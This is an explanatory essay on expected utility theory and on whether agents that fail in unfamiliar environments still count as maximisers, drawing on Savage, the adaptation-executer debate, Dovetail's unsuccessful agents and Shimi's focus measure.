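# Does an agent that fails in an unfamiliar environment still maximise expected utility?

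## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how an agent (a person, an animal, a firm or a machine) should choose when it cannot be sure how its acts will turn out. Each possible outcome of an act is given a number for how much the agent values it. The act's expected utility is the average of these numbers, with likelier outcomes counting for more. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which roughly means choosing well given one's aims. It also sets out four challenges to the theory, which concern infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion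 to risk.

An agent that chooses well in one environment can choose badly in another because it expects the new environment to resemble the old one. Such an agent might be maximising expected utility with inaccurate beliefs. Or perhaps it never maximised anything, and had habits that happened to work in the environment where it acquired them. The right description depends partly on what "maximises" means, and people use the word to make several different claims.

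Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces expected utility theory to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced the money with the satisfaction it brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer. Both men took the probabilities as given, and Bernoulli used the same utility function for everybody. In the twentieth century, theorists let each agent have its own utilities, and then its own probabilities. They needed that last step to describe an agent as maximising expected utility based on mistaken beliefs.

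### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence (here called an outcome) as anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in the state where it is good and ruins the other five eggs in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the omelet but leaves a saucer to wash.

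Write P(s) for the probability the agent gives to state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a has in that state. The expected utility of the act is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) U(a, s), summed over all states s.

A forager finds red berries and can eat them or leave them. It values a meal at 10, sickness at −20 and going without at 0.

| Act | Berries safe | Berries poisonous |
|---|---|---|
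| Eat | meal: 10 | sickness: −20 |
| Leave | nothing: 0 | nothing: 0 |

Where the forager grew up, red berries are safe with probability 0.9, which is also the forager's estimate. Eating has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and leaving has 0, so it eats. It then wanders into a new valley where red berries look the same but are safe with probability only 0.3. The true average utility of eating there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11. The forager does not know this, so it still expects 7 and eats.

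If the berries are safe with probability p, eating them has an expected utility of 30p − 20, which is positive when p is above two thirds. The home figure is above two thirds and the valley figure is well below it. The forager has the same preferences in both places and chooses acts from its beliefs in the same way, but in the valley its beliefs no longer match the berries.

The example uses two kinds of probability. The forager's 0.9 is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident the forager is. The valley's 0.3 is a true probability, which we can treat here as the share of red berries there that are safe. Savage built the theory on subjective probability and thought the usual accounts of true probability were circular. The example doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because a share of berries can be counted. When the two numbers differ, the forager has mismatched expectations.

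The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, draws the same distinction for agents that act over many steps. Such an agent has a world-model, which is a set of probabilities for what it will observe and how its actions will change things, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action from what it has observed so far. A utility-maximising agent picks the policy with the highest average utility over the futures that its world-model predicts, but that model may be wrong. In Levine's example, a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza sets it down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

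### What the theorems prove

The utilities in the table look arbitrary, and few agents could report such numbers about themselves. Theorists address this with representation theorems. They start with a ranking of options and prove that, if the ranking meets certain conditions, numbers exist that reproduce it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first of the two classic theorems in 1944. The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with stated probabilities. Levine gives four axioms for ranking them. Any two lotteries must be comparable (completeness). An agent that ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, must rank L at least as high as N (transitivity). Small changes in probability must not cause abrupt reversals in the ranking (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change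 their order (independence). If a ranking satisfies all four, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

The utilities in the forager's table describe how the forager would choose among gambles. Sickness is set at −20 and a meal at 10. If the forager finds going without exactly as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the meal and a one-third chance of sickness, then going without must have utility 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−20) = 0. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the ratios of differences between utilities are not. On any permitted scale, going without is twice as far above sickness as it is below a meal.

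These lotteries have given probabilities, so they cannot represent an agent that gets the probabilities wrong. Savage's theorem can, because it starts from a ranking of acts, without probabilities. The first of its seven postulates is that the ranking is complete and transitive. The second makes precise what Savage called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would, should buy it without waiting for the election. Formally, if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those states must not affect how the acts compare. The third postulate is that learning which states obtain never reverses the order of two outcomes.

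Probabilities then come out of bets. Suppose someone holds a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer a dollar for correctly guessing that one or the other is good, promising to replace both eggs with sound ones whatever happens. If the person stakes the chance of the dollar on the brown egg, then the brown egg's being good is more probable to that person. Savage also required that the size of the prize make no difference to which event the person bets on. A further postulate turns such comparisons into numbers. The theorem's conclusion is that a coherent ranking of acts fixes one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. (The uniqueness depends on treating an outcome as worth the same in every state; without that assumption, different pairs of beliefs and utilities can fit the same choices.)

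### Coherence without accuracy

Neither theorem requires the agent's probabilities to be correct. Given any probabilities for the states and any utilities for the outcomes, the formula assigns every act a number. Ranking acts by these numbers gives a complete and transitive ranking, because the ordering of numbers is itself complete and transitive. The ranking also satisfies the sure-thing principle, because if two acts share their outcomes in some states, those states add equal terms to both sums, and the terms cancel. (Savage's more technical postulates need a richer stock of states, which one can supply by adding an unlimited run of coin tosses to the berries.) None of this depends on the share of safe berries in the valley, so a forager with P(safe) = 0.9 has a coherent ranking of acts there, as it does anywhere else.

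The standard arguments for the axioms do not apply to the forager's failure either. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, sets out two of them in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. If an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, a trader can charge it a small fee for each exchange until it has the item it started with and less money. And if an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that loses money however the event turns out. Both arguments concern losses that are certain in every state. The forager's loss is not certain, because it gets its meal if the berries are safe, and it does badly on average only because of the conditions in the valley. Conversely, a forager could know the true odds everywhere and still fail the axioms, even at home, because it ranked three foods in a circle.

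Savage explicitly gave the theory this limited scope, calling it "a code of consistency for the person applying it" rather than a system of predictions about the world. On his view, two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, and a person's opinions may reflect experience or even biological inheritance, with no compelling argument behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* similarly describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that does not address which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation.

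Some economists think this standard is too weak. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) imagine a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world. The student fails the preliminary exams and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Because the student had given zero probability to being anything less than brilliant, and the rule can never raise a probability of zero, the student concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognise the student's brilliance. The student may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout, yet most people would call the student deluded. Gilboa and colleagues infer that satisfying the axioms is not enough for rational belief, and they want a theory of how beliefs form.

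The example is extreme because the student starts from certainty. Savage pointed out that, in certain contexts, enough evidence will almost surely bring two opinions close together if neither starts out extreme. A forager that gave even a little weight to the possibility of more poisonous valleys would grow warier as it kept falling sick. So coherence constrains how the forager's beliefs change, but not where they start or how much harm it suffers before it corrects them. The theorems show that an agent with a false belief can still be an expected-utility maximiser in Savage's sense, but they do not show that the agent is rational if "rational" includes having beliefs that fit the evidence.

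### Three readings of "maximises"

Taken most literally, the claim is that the agent calculates expected utility internally. The forager would store an estimate of 0.9 and a value for each outcome, then multiply, add and compare 7 with 0. Some software works roughly like this, but few agents could do the full calculation. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a robot that assigns probabilities and utilities to just 50 logically independent propositions. These have 2^50 possible combinations of truth and falsity, so without simplifying assumptions the robot would need to store about two quadrillion numbers. Designers therefore assume that many propositions are independent of one another, or that the next state depends only on the present one, and even then they usually have to approximate.

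Schwarz also argues that the principle never required the calculation. It specifies which acts to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Calculating is itself an act that takes time and effort, so stopping to compute is often worse than just turning left or right. A musician who worked out the expected utility of each note would ruin the performance. On this account, habits, instincts and rules of thumb can be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, although many writers present them as alternatives to it.

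An as-if maximiser is a system whose choices match those of an expected-utility maximiser, whatever happens inside it. Suppose a second forager follows a rule of eating any red berries it sees, without comparing options. If the only choice is whether to eat red berries at home, the two foragers behave identically. Now suppose there is also a pile of nuts that both foragers value at 8 and that is certainly safe. The first forager takes the nuts, since 8 is more than 7, while the second still eats the berries. A claim that an agent maximises in the as-if sense therefore covers what it would do across a range of options, including ones it has not yet met.

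The word "maximises" can also help explain how the agent came to be built as it is. Suppose that at home the foragers that ate red berries left more offspring than those that did not, so the habit spread. Then something like maximisation happened over generations. The number of offspring rose, though the forager need not care about it, and the relevant probability was the true one at home. Levine offers this kind of explanation for why agents in general might come to look like maximisers. Traders can exploit an agent with circular preferences, so competition may favour agents that are well modelled as pursuing an objective, even if nobody designed them to. The main way to train AI agents is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that its acts earn a higher numerical reward.

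Explaining how an agent came about does not establish that it calculates expected utility or that its choices fit the pattern of maximising it. Levine notes that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. The three claims also need different evidence, and an agent could satisfy any one of them and not another. Checking for the calculation requires examining the agent's workings, checking for the pattern requires varying its options and observing what it chooses, and checking the claim about origin requires the history of its selection or training.

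### Mental states or redescribed choices

Philosophers and economists also disagree about what the probabilities and utilities refer to. On the mental reading, they describe beliefs and preferences that the agent really has and that together cause its acts. This is weaker than the claim that the agent calculates expected utilities internally, because a belief and a desire can produce an act without any arithmetic. On the behavioural reading, to prefer x to y is simply to choose x over y, or to be disposed to, and the probabilities and utilities are a convenient summary of such choices. Buchak adds that there are intermediate positions. A functionalist, for instance, holds that utility is psychologically real but partly constituted by its role in preference.

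Thoma (2021) reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers who write on the subject favour the mental reading. Hausman treats a preference as an overall comparative evaluation, Richard Bradley and James Joyce hold similar views, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a functionalist version. The behavioural reading is still common in economics. It goes back to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without reference to subjective states. Its best-known recent defenders are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who write that on the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". A few philosophers, including Thoma, also favour the behavioural reading.

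The case for the behavioural reading rests largely on its generality. People choose by habit, on impulse, out of duty and after long thought, and researchers have also fitted decision theory to the choices of rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory about patterns of choice can cover all these cases without settling what goes on in the chooser's head. Thoma also argues that it is implausible that people have a separate mental attitude to each option in a decision model. Everyday explanations mention broad desires, such as wanting coffee, but the options in a model must include everything that matters to the choice, such as having coffee in the morning, when one is not running late and there is enough left for a flatmate.

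Hausman's main objection is a case of false belief, so it is relevant to the forager. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead, does not know that she has taken a sleeping potion, and kills himself, although he could have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, then Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without some premise about beliefs. Using hypothetical choices instead of actual ones does not help, since what people would choose also depends on what they believe their options to be.

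Thoma accepts that the modeller must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes or perceives about them, but holds that, given such a description, preference can still be nothing more than choice. Hausman replies that we cannot observe choices described this way without information about the agent's beliefs, so the behavioural reading loses the advantage Samuelson wanted from it. Hausman seems right about this, but Thoma's argument from generality does not depend on Samuelson's aim, so Hausman's point does not defeat it.

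We have to make the same concession for the forager. If we describe its act using the true odds in the valley, it took a 70 per cent risk of sickness when it could have gone without the food, and an observer would conclude that it does not much mind being sick. As the forager sees it, though, it chose something that would very likely give it a meal. We need this second description if we want to attribute the mistake to the forager's beliefs and leave its preferences unchanged, so we have to know something about what it expects.

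## Does failure in an unfamiliar environment show that an agent is not a maximiser?

We know what the forager expects because we invented it, but we have to study real organisms to find out. According to a well-known view, they do not maximise even their own reproduction, the most obvious candidate. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that we should think of individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers to reproduce. Fitness is roughly reproductive success, and inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, who share many of its genes.

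An adaptation-executer acts on traits that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not those traits help it now. Tooby and Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, argue that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. Selection makes a trait more common only after its bearers have left more offspring than others, so an animal that meets something its ancestors never met has to deal with it using the traits it already has.

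### Taste buds and screwdrivers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, popularised the thesis in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and vital, and people who liked them found calories. People in rich countries can now eat enough calories to harm themselves, but they like sugar and fat as much as ever. Their taste buds also don't detect that bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied. Yudkowsky argues that nobody deliberately maximising their inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is too strong, as one reader remarked, because a single cookie has almost no effect on how many offspring a person has. According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste buds were fitness maximisers, people who ate too many calories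 and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Yudkowsky thinks people make mistakes here because they confuse several facts about an object, which he distinguishes using the example of a Phillips screwdriver. The cause of the screwdriver is a designer who imagined it turning screws. Its consequence may be something the designer never imagined, such as a cut hand. Its meaning depends on the user, who may want a weapon or a chisel. Only its shape is in the screwdriver itself, so it will not change to fit a flat-head screw, even though the designer meant it to turn screws.

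Taste buds evolved, without a designer, because a long series of ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and had children. A taste bud is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes the organism want more of whatever it has just eaten. In a modern city, it may lead someone to plan how to get chocolate, then gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children, the reverse of its effect on those ancestors. Yudkowsky also rejects the compromise that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society, because people do not ask themselves what would have worked for their ancestors, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate.

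### Tyler's reply

In the comments on *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution as a process of optimisation, called the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness mostly false. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the act that looks best given its expectations, which does not guarantee a good outcome. Tyler argued that organisms maximise expected fitness in the same way, and that nobody had ever believed they maximise their actual fitness. When an organism enters an unfamiliar environment, its expectations "may not necessarily be a good match for reality". But if it still works at all, it probably still chooses the acts with the highest expected fitness, and so is still a maximiser.

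Tyler compared organisms with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue maximises the expected value of its chess positions by executing instructions. Tyler thought Tooby and Cosmides had confused two levels of explanation, because maximising expected fitness explains why organisms behave as they do and executing adaptations explains how. Because its resources are limited and its program is imperfect, Deep Blue can also have wrong expectations and lose.

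One objection is that organisms may maximise something other than expected fitness, such as expected happiness, which drugs can now separate from fitness. Tyler replied that any expected-fitness maximiser has to represent expected fitness internally in some form, and that it then maximises that representation. He thought the same was true of Deep Blue. He also denied that individual failures count against his view. Mutations, disease, limited resources and bad luck leave many organisms with few descendants, and he noted that most males fail even in the environment their ancestors prepared them for.

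### Small families

One commenter thought Deep Blue was a poor comparison because the program evaluates how well it is doing at chess and tries to do better, while animals do not think about fitness. They think about surviving, eating and finding mates, which usually lead to offspring in a natural environment. The commenter also cited a definition from Tyler's own website, in which an expected-utility maximiser considers its actions, computes their consequences and rates them with a utility function, and objected that even the higher mammals hardly do this. Tyler answered that real organisms approximate it, and pointed to research on the role of prediction in the brain. He also asked the commenter to take the phrase "as a behaviourist would", so that it applies to any organism that responds to its inputs roughly as an expected-fitness maximiser would.

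The same commenter argued that many people knowingly choose not to maximise their fitness by using contraception and having small families. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who understands fitness as well as anyone, has one child, though a man of his status could presumably have had many more. Tyler replied that contraception does not necessarily reduce inclusive fitness, because it can help a family concentrate its resources on fewer children, who may then compete better.

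This objection matters more than the ones about cookies and taste buds, because false beliefs cannot explain the behaviour. The forager would stop eating the valley's berries if it learned the true odds, but a couple who use condoms already know what condoms do and use them for that reason. If small families leave fewer descendants in the long run, couples who know this and still choose them want something other than descendants. Tyler's view therefore requires either that small families are good for fitness or that the couples are mistaken about how family size affects it. Counting grandchildren and great-grandchildren could test the first possibility.

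Another commenter, Z. M. Davis, argued that fitness is a poor guide to what people will do, and distinguished two senses of "trying to maximize expected fitness". The broad sense covers everything that any evolved creature does, so it predicts less than the creature's explicit goals do (other critics have said that the theory could explain anything). The narrow sense means that organisms explicitly aim at fitness, which Davis thought was obviously false. Tyler answered that most organisms certainly act as though they care about fitness, and suggested kicking a man in the testicles or threatening his son to see the results. Davis replied that a kick in the testicles hurts. Selection explains why it hurts, but anyone who knows that it hurts can predict the reaction without evolutionary theory.

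Tyler had also suggested that introspection may conceal people's real motives, since the best way to seem an altruist is to believe that one is. Davis did not see what a hidden motive would add, since evolution can explain why sugar tastes good, why injury feels bad and why people deceive themselves easily. Davis also pointed out that a selfish gene does not make a selfish person. A parent may nurse a sick child out of pure love and, in doing so, help spread the parent's genes. Someone who avoids having children because they are a burden may be acting selfishly, but this hinders the spread of that person's genes.

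A later essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, restates the critics' position. It says that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. It describes this claim as hopefully uncontroversial, but also reports a good deal of pushback. It also makes the more contested claim that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

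### Whose expectations?

Early in the exchange, the commenter who had objected to the Deep Blue comparison asked what "expected" could mean for organisms that are not conscious, or not thinking about fitness. Tyler replied that biologists use "expected fitness" to answer the complaint that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. In that use, the expectation is the biologist's prediction of how well an organism will reproduce in a specified environment. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, quotes the biologist Alan Grafen, who similarly defines fitness as the average number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce. The average matters because an individual may have many offspring through luck.

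An expected value depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the utilities in the berry table measure effects on the number of offspring. Eating in the valley then has an expected value of 7 under the forager's probabilities and −11 under the valley's. The claim that the forager maximises expected fitness in the valley is therefore true if "expected" refers to the forager's probabilities, but false if it refers to the valley's. Tyler's reply requires the forager's probabilities, and the biologist's usage he cites does not provide them.

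A creature without a brain may have nothing to supply expectations. Tyler wrote that the "expectations" of plants are mostly that the world resembles the one their ancestors experienced. This amounts to saying that a plant's fixed responses suited its ancestors' environment, which Tooby and Cosmides also believe. The two sides agree about how the plant works but disagree about whether to call this an expectation. They can disagree about more when an animal learns, because its experience can change what it expects.

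### Testing the argument

"Maximises" can mean that an agent calculates expected utilities, that its choices fit those of a maximiser, or that a maximising process produced the agent. The argument between Tyler and his critics differs under each reading.

Failure neither refutes nor supports the claim that organisms calculate expected fitness. An organism can calculate correctly from false premises, as when the forager calculates an expected fitness of 7 and eats a poisonous berry. But a forager that eats anything red, without calculating anything, falls sick in the valley just as often. To settle the question, we have to look at how the organism works. Tyler's critics have the better case here, because a sugar sensor wired to a reward circuit does not estimate how many offspring a meal will lead to.

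Pleasure does not seem to represent expected fitness in the way that Deep Blue's score represents its chance of winning, though Tyler could say that it does. A chess program recognises checkmate and ranks it above any other score, so it will give up material, even its queen, if its search finds a forced win. People who learn that they can have sex without reproducing often do so, choosing the pleasure over fitness.

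The distinction between how and why also fits Deep Blue better than it fits taste buds. Deep Blue's instructions search through moves and compare scores, so executing them and maximising are one process described in two ways. When a taste bud responds to sugar, nothing in the response compares numbers of offspring. Any comparison took place among the ancestors, some of whom left more descendants than others. Selection can therefore explain why the taste exists without the person who has it maximising anything. One commenter accepted that the two explanations are compatible, but thought the distinction still mattered to anyone interested in the organisms themselves rather than in the process that created them.

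Suppose instead that organisms only behave as if they maximised expected fitness, which is what Tyler meant when he invoked behaviourism. One bad result in a new environment doesn't refute this, because an as-if maximiser whose expectations don't fit the environment would get the same result. We learn more by changing what the organism knows or what it can choose. If people ate too much sugar because they expected a famine, convincing them that the shops will stay full should reduce their appetite, but mostly it doesn't. One could reply that the appetite embodies a belief that no evidence can change. Contraception is stronger evidence, since people keep choosing small families even when they know the facts. Both examples count against fitness as the utility function, though people may still behave as if they maximised something else.

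In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler offers a rival to fitness. Dawkins had asked what a divine engineer would have been trying to maximise in designing living things, and answered "DNA survival". In the thread, Tyler described an expected-fitness maximiser as an expected-utility maximiser with God's utility function. But his essay argues that this function is the production of entropy, roughly the rate at which living things turn ordered energy into waste heat, because it explains about the same things as DNA survival and more. If so, we can observe that an organism behaves as if it were maximising something without knowing what that thing is. We therefore have to say what the organism was supposed to maximise before we can judge whether it has failed in an unfamiliar environment.

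The third possibility is that fitness is relevant only to the organism's history. According to Symons, calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now. Present failure cannot refute such a claim. Even an adaptation that is working does not always go with reproductive success. If fever fights infection, individuals with the highest fevers may still have fewer offspring than individuals who never caught the disease. Evidence for an adaptation comes mainly from its design. For example, we can learn that the lens of the eye is for focusing light without counting the children of short-sighted people.

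Symons adds that we can still learn from failures in new environments. He calls such environments "natural experiments", and one of his examples is tobacco and cannabis use among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa who had only recently acquired these drugs. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half of Efe men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back to get about twelve hours' supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives.

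Some researchers would respond by looking for a hidden reproductive benefit. Symons sees no theoretical reason to expect smoking to have one, and would rather study what the drugs do to the brain. The example also fits the poor-beliefs answer badly, because smokers can walk nine hours for cannabis without believing it will bring them wives or children. A simpler explanation is that the drug acts on whatever makes people want things, so they want the drug.

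Tyler and his critics are partly answering different questions, as Davis suspected. Tyler explains behaviour by the history of selection and then treats the organism as having expectations, although selection had none. His critics mostly want to know what the organism calculates or cares about. The two sides also disagree about facts, including how small families affect the number of descendants and whether people have a hidden motive to reproduce. Tyler is right that an agent can fail in an unfamiliar environment and still be a maximiser. But he needs separate evidence that organisms were maximising expected fitness in the first place, and the choices people knowingly make about having children suggest that humans, at least, were not.

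A later commenter argued that selection should turn adaptation-executers into fitness maximisers, because an organism that maximises its fitness will by definition have higher fitness than one that does not. The commenter added that humans and many other animals can learn, so they can do more than execute inherited traits. But learning is itself an inherited trait, and an animal can use it to get food or company without aiming at descendants. The commenter's first claim is also true by definition only of organisms that succeed in maximising their fitness. An animal that tried to calculate its fitness might do worse than one that followed a good rule, since calculation takes time and energy and the effects on distant descendants are very hard to predict.

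### Five ways to fail

*Unsuccessful agents*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, defends a view close to Tyler's. It argues that being an agent depends on internal structure, so a working utility-maximisation algorithm is still an agent when placed where it cannot succeed, and a good formal definition should detect it. Much of the related research defines agents by their behaviour, so some researchers would consider an "unsuccessful agent" a contradiction. Dovetail describes four kinds of environment that would defeat a real agent: one where the agent has no input or output, one where it observes a great deal but nothing relevant to what it values, one that its models are too limited to approximate, and one that works out what the agent wants and brings about the opposite.

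Combining Dovetail's list with the failures that Tyler mentions gives at least five causes, and better beliefs would not prevent all of them.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would more accurate beliefs have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The forager thinks 90 per cent of the valley's red berries are safe, but only 30 per cent are. | Yes. It would have left them alone. |
| Missing information | The forager knows that 30 per cent are safe but cannot tell which, so it leaves them all and goes hungry. | Its estimate is already correct. It needs a way to tell the berries apart. |
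| Too little computation | A chess program knows the rules and the position but cannot search far enough to find the winning move. | It has all the facts and needs more time or a better method. |
| An adversary | A rival sees which bush the forager wants and strips it first. | Only if the forager can do something the rival cannot block. |
| Bad luck | At home, where 90 per cent are safe, the forager eats a berry and falls sick. | No. Its estimate was correct and eating was the best act. |

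If the forager correctly estimates that each berry in the valley has a 0.3 chance of being safe, it leaves them all and gets 0. If it could test each one, it would eat only the safe ones and average 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 per berry. It therefore loses 3 per berry because it lacks information, even though none of its beliefs are false. An agent that makes no mistakes can also often have bad luck. If the forager eats ten berries at home, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of being poisonous, the chance that it falls sick at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

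Limited computation is harder to fit into the theory. Tyler counts it as a source of wrong expectations, and in one sense it is, because Deep Blue may score a lost position as a good one. But the rules of chess and the position determine whether White can force a win. The standard theory assumes an agent that knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so such an agent would never need to guess. A program that misjudges a position therefore falls short of the ideal in its reasoning, even if it knows the rules and the position.

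Dovetail's argument starts from a system that we already know is running a maximisation algorithm, so it is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent must succeed. It doesn't help someone who watches an animal fail and wonders whether the animal was running such an algorithm. Most of the causes in the table would affect both a forager that checks the odds and one that eats anything red.

### Trying without winning

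Adam Shimi's *Focus* (2020) proposes a way to measure whether a system is trying to achieve a goal, regardless of whether it succeeds. It begins with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which would consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero. It seems wrong to say that AlphaGo would therefore stop playing to win, since a bad Go player has the same goal as a good one. Many people follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour accurately and efficiently. Some add that the prediction must be that the system will achieve the goal, which would imply that AlphaGo isn't trying to win against AlphaZero. Shimi allows that some minimum of competence may be necessary, since if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying at all.

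Shimi's measure, focus, compares a system with others that learned to pursue a given goal. The system's policy, π, gives its action in each state, and the goal, G, is a set of states. Computing focus takes three steps.

1. Define a reward of 1 in every state that belongs to G and 0 in every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward, including those from early in training. Call this set Pol(G).
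3. Measure the distance d from π to the set. If the policies always choose the same action in the same state, one can count the states in which two policies differ.

Focus is inversely proportional to the distance:

focus(π, G) ∝ 1 / d(π, Pol(G)).

If we measure focus by the distance to the nearest policy in Pol(G), a system that differs from that policy in 5 states is four times as focused as one that differs in 20. Because Pol(G) includes half-trained policies, a weak player can be as focused on winning as a strong one. AlphaGo learned to win partly through this kind of training, so it should score highly no matter how often AlphaZero beats it.

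Shimi acknowledged that "all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce" are impossible to compute and perhaps not well defined, so one might have to settle for a single learning algorithm. Training also has to start from some policy, and if zero training counts, every policy belongs to Pol(G) and every system is perfectly focused on every goal. To avoid this, Shimi suggested requiring enough training for the algorithm to update its estimate of every state at least once. Every system also has maximal focus on a trivial goal, such as a G that contains every state, so Shimi wanted to give less weight to goals that are easier to satisfy.

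The training requirement makes focus hard to use in unfamiliar environments. A commenter preparing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that the simplest learning algorithms keep a separate entry for each state. Updating one entry doesn't change the others, so these algorithms do not generalise to states they have not visited. If training has to cover every state, then in effect no state is unfamiliar to the resulting policy. Shimi agreed that this limits the use of focus. Another commenter added that a Go program that had visited every possible position would be extremely capable, so the requirement brings back the competence that Shimi wanted to remove.

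Using all possible algorithms instead of a few does not solve the problem, because some of them output a fixed policy whenever they receive the goal G. Such a policy would count as focused on G, whatever it did.

Focus may also fail to distinguish two goals. One commenter imagined a row of states, from each of which an agent can move on to the next or go back to the start. One agent learns to reach state k and another learns to reach state k + 1. Their policies differ only at state k, where the first agent goes back and the second moves on. With a thousand states they agree on 999, and the proportion on which they differ shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer. Each agent is then almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. An observer who watched the agents at state k would see the difference, so Shimi's reply that perhaps we cannot distinguish the two goals from behaviour seems too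 quick. The difference barely affects the measure because focus counts every state equally.

Another objection is that a system that only ever fetches bananas would count as maximally focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess", since fetching bananas achieves it. The commenter who raised this proposed defining a goal across many environments and taking the system's lowest focus in any of them. The test would then include a room with no bananas but with a chessboard on which the system could win in one move. If the system knew how to play but ignored the winning move, that would show it had only ever cared about bananas. Shimi liked the idea but doubted that it solved the problem, because adding states to a goal can never lower a system's focus on it.

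## Is the claim empty if some utility function fits any behaviour?

Goals that any behaviour can satisfy caused trouble for Shimi's measure, and they cause more for expected utility theory. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The system always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that just twitches, and notes that others had made the observation before. If twitching counts as maximising, then an agent that fails in an unfamiliar environment is still a maximiser, but only because any behaviour would count.

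### A utility function for anything

Let h be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let π(h) be the act it chooses after h. The trivial utility function is

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The function needs a small change if utilities add up over time. Suppose the system's rule takes it over a cliff on its fourth step. Following the rule earns 4 points and then nothing more. Stopping at the edge loses the fourth point but lets the system earn one at each of the next ten steps, for a total of 13. A maximiser would stop, so the function doesn't fit the system's behaviour. The change is to score 0 for every step after the first departure from the rule. Stopping then earns only 3 points, so going over the cliff is the best choice.

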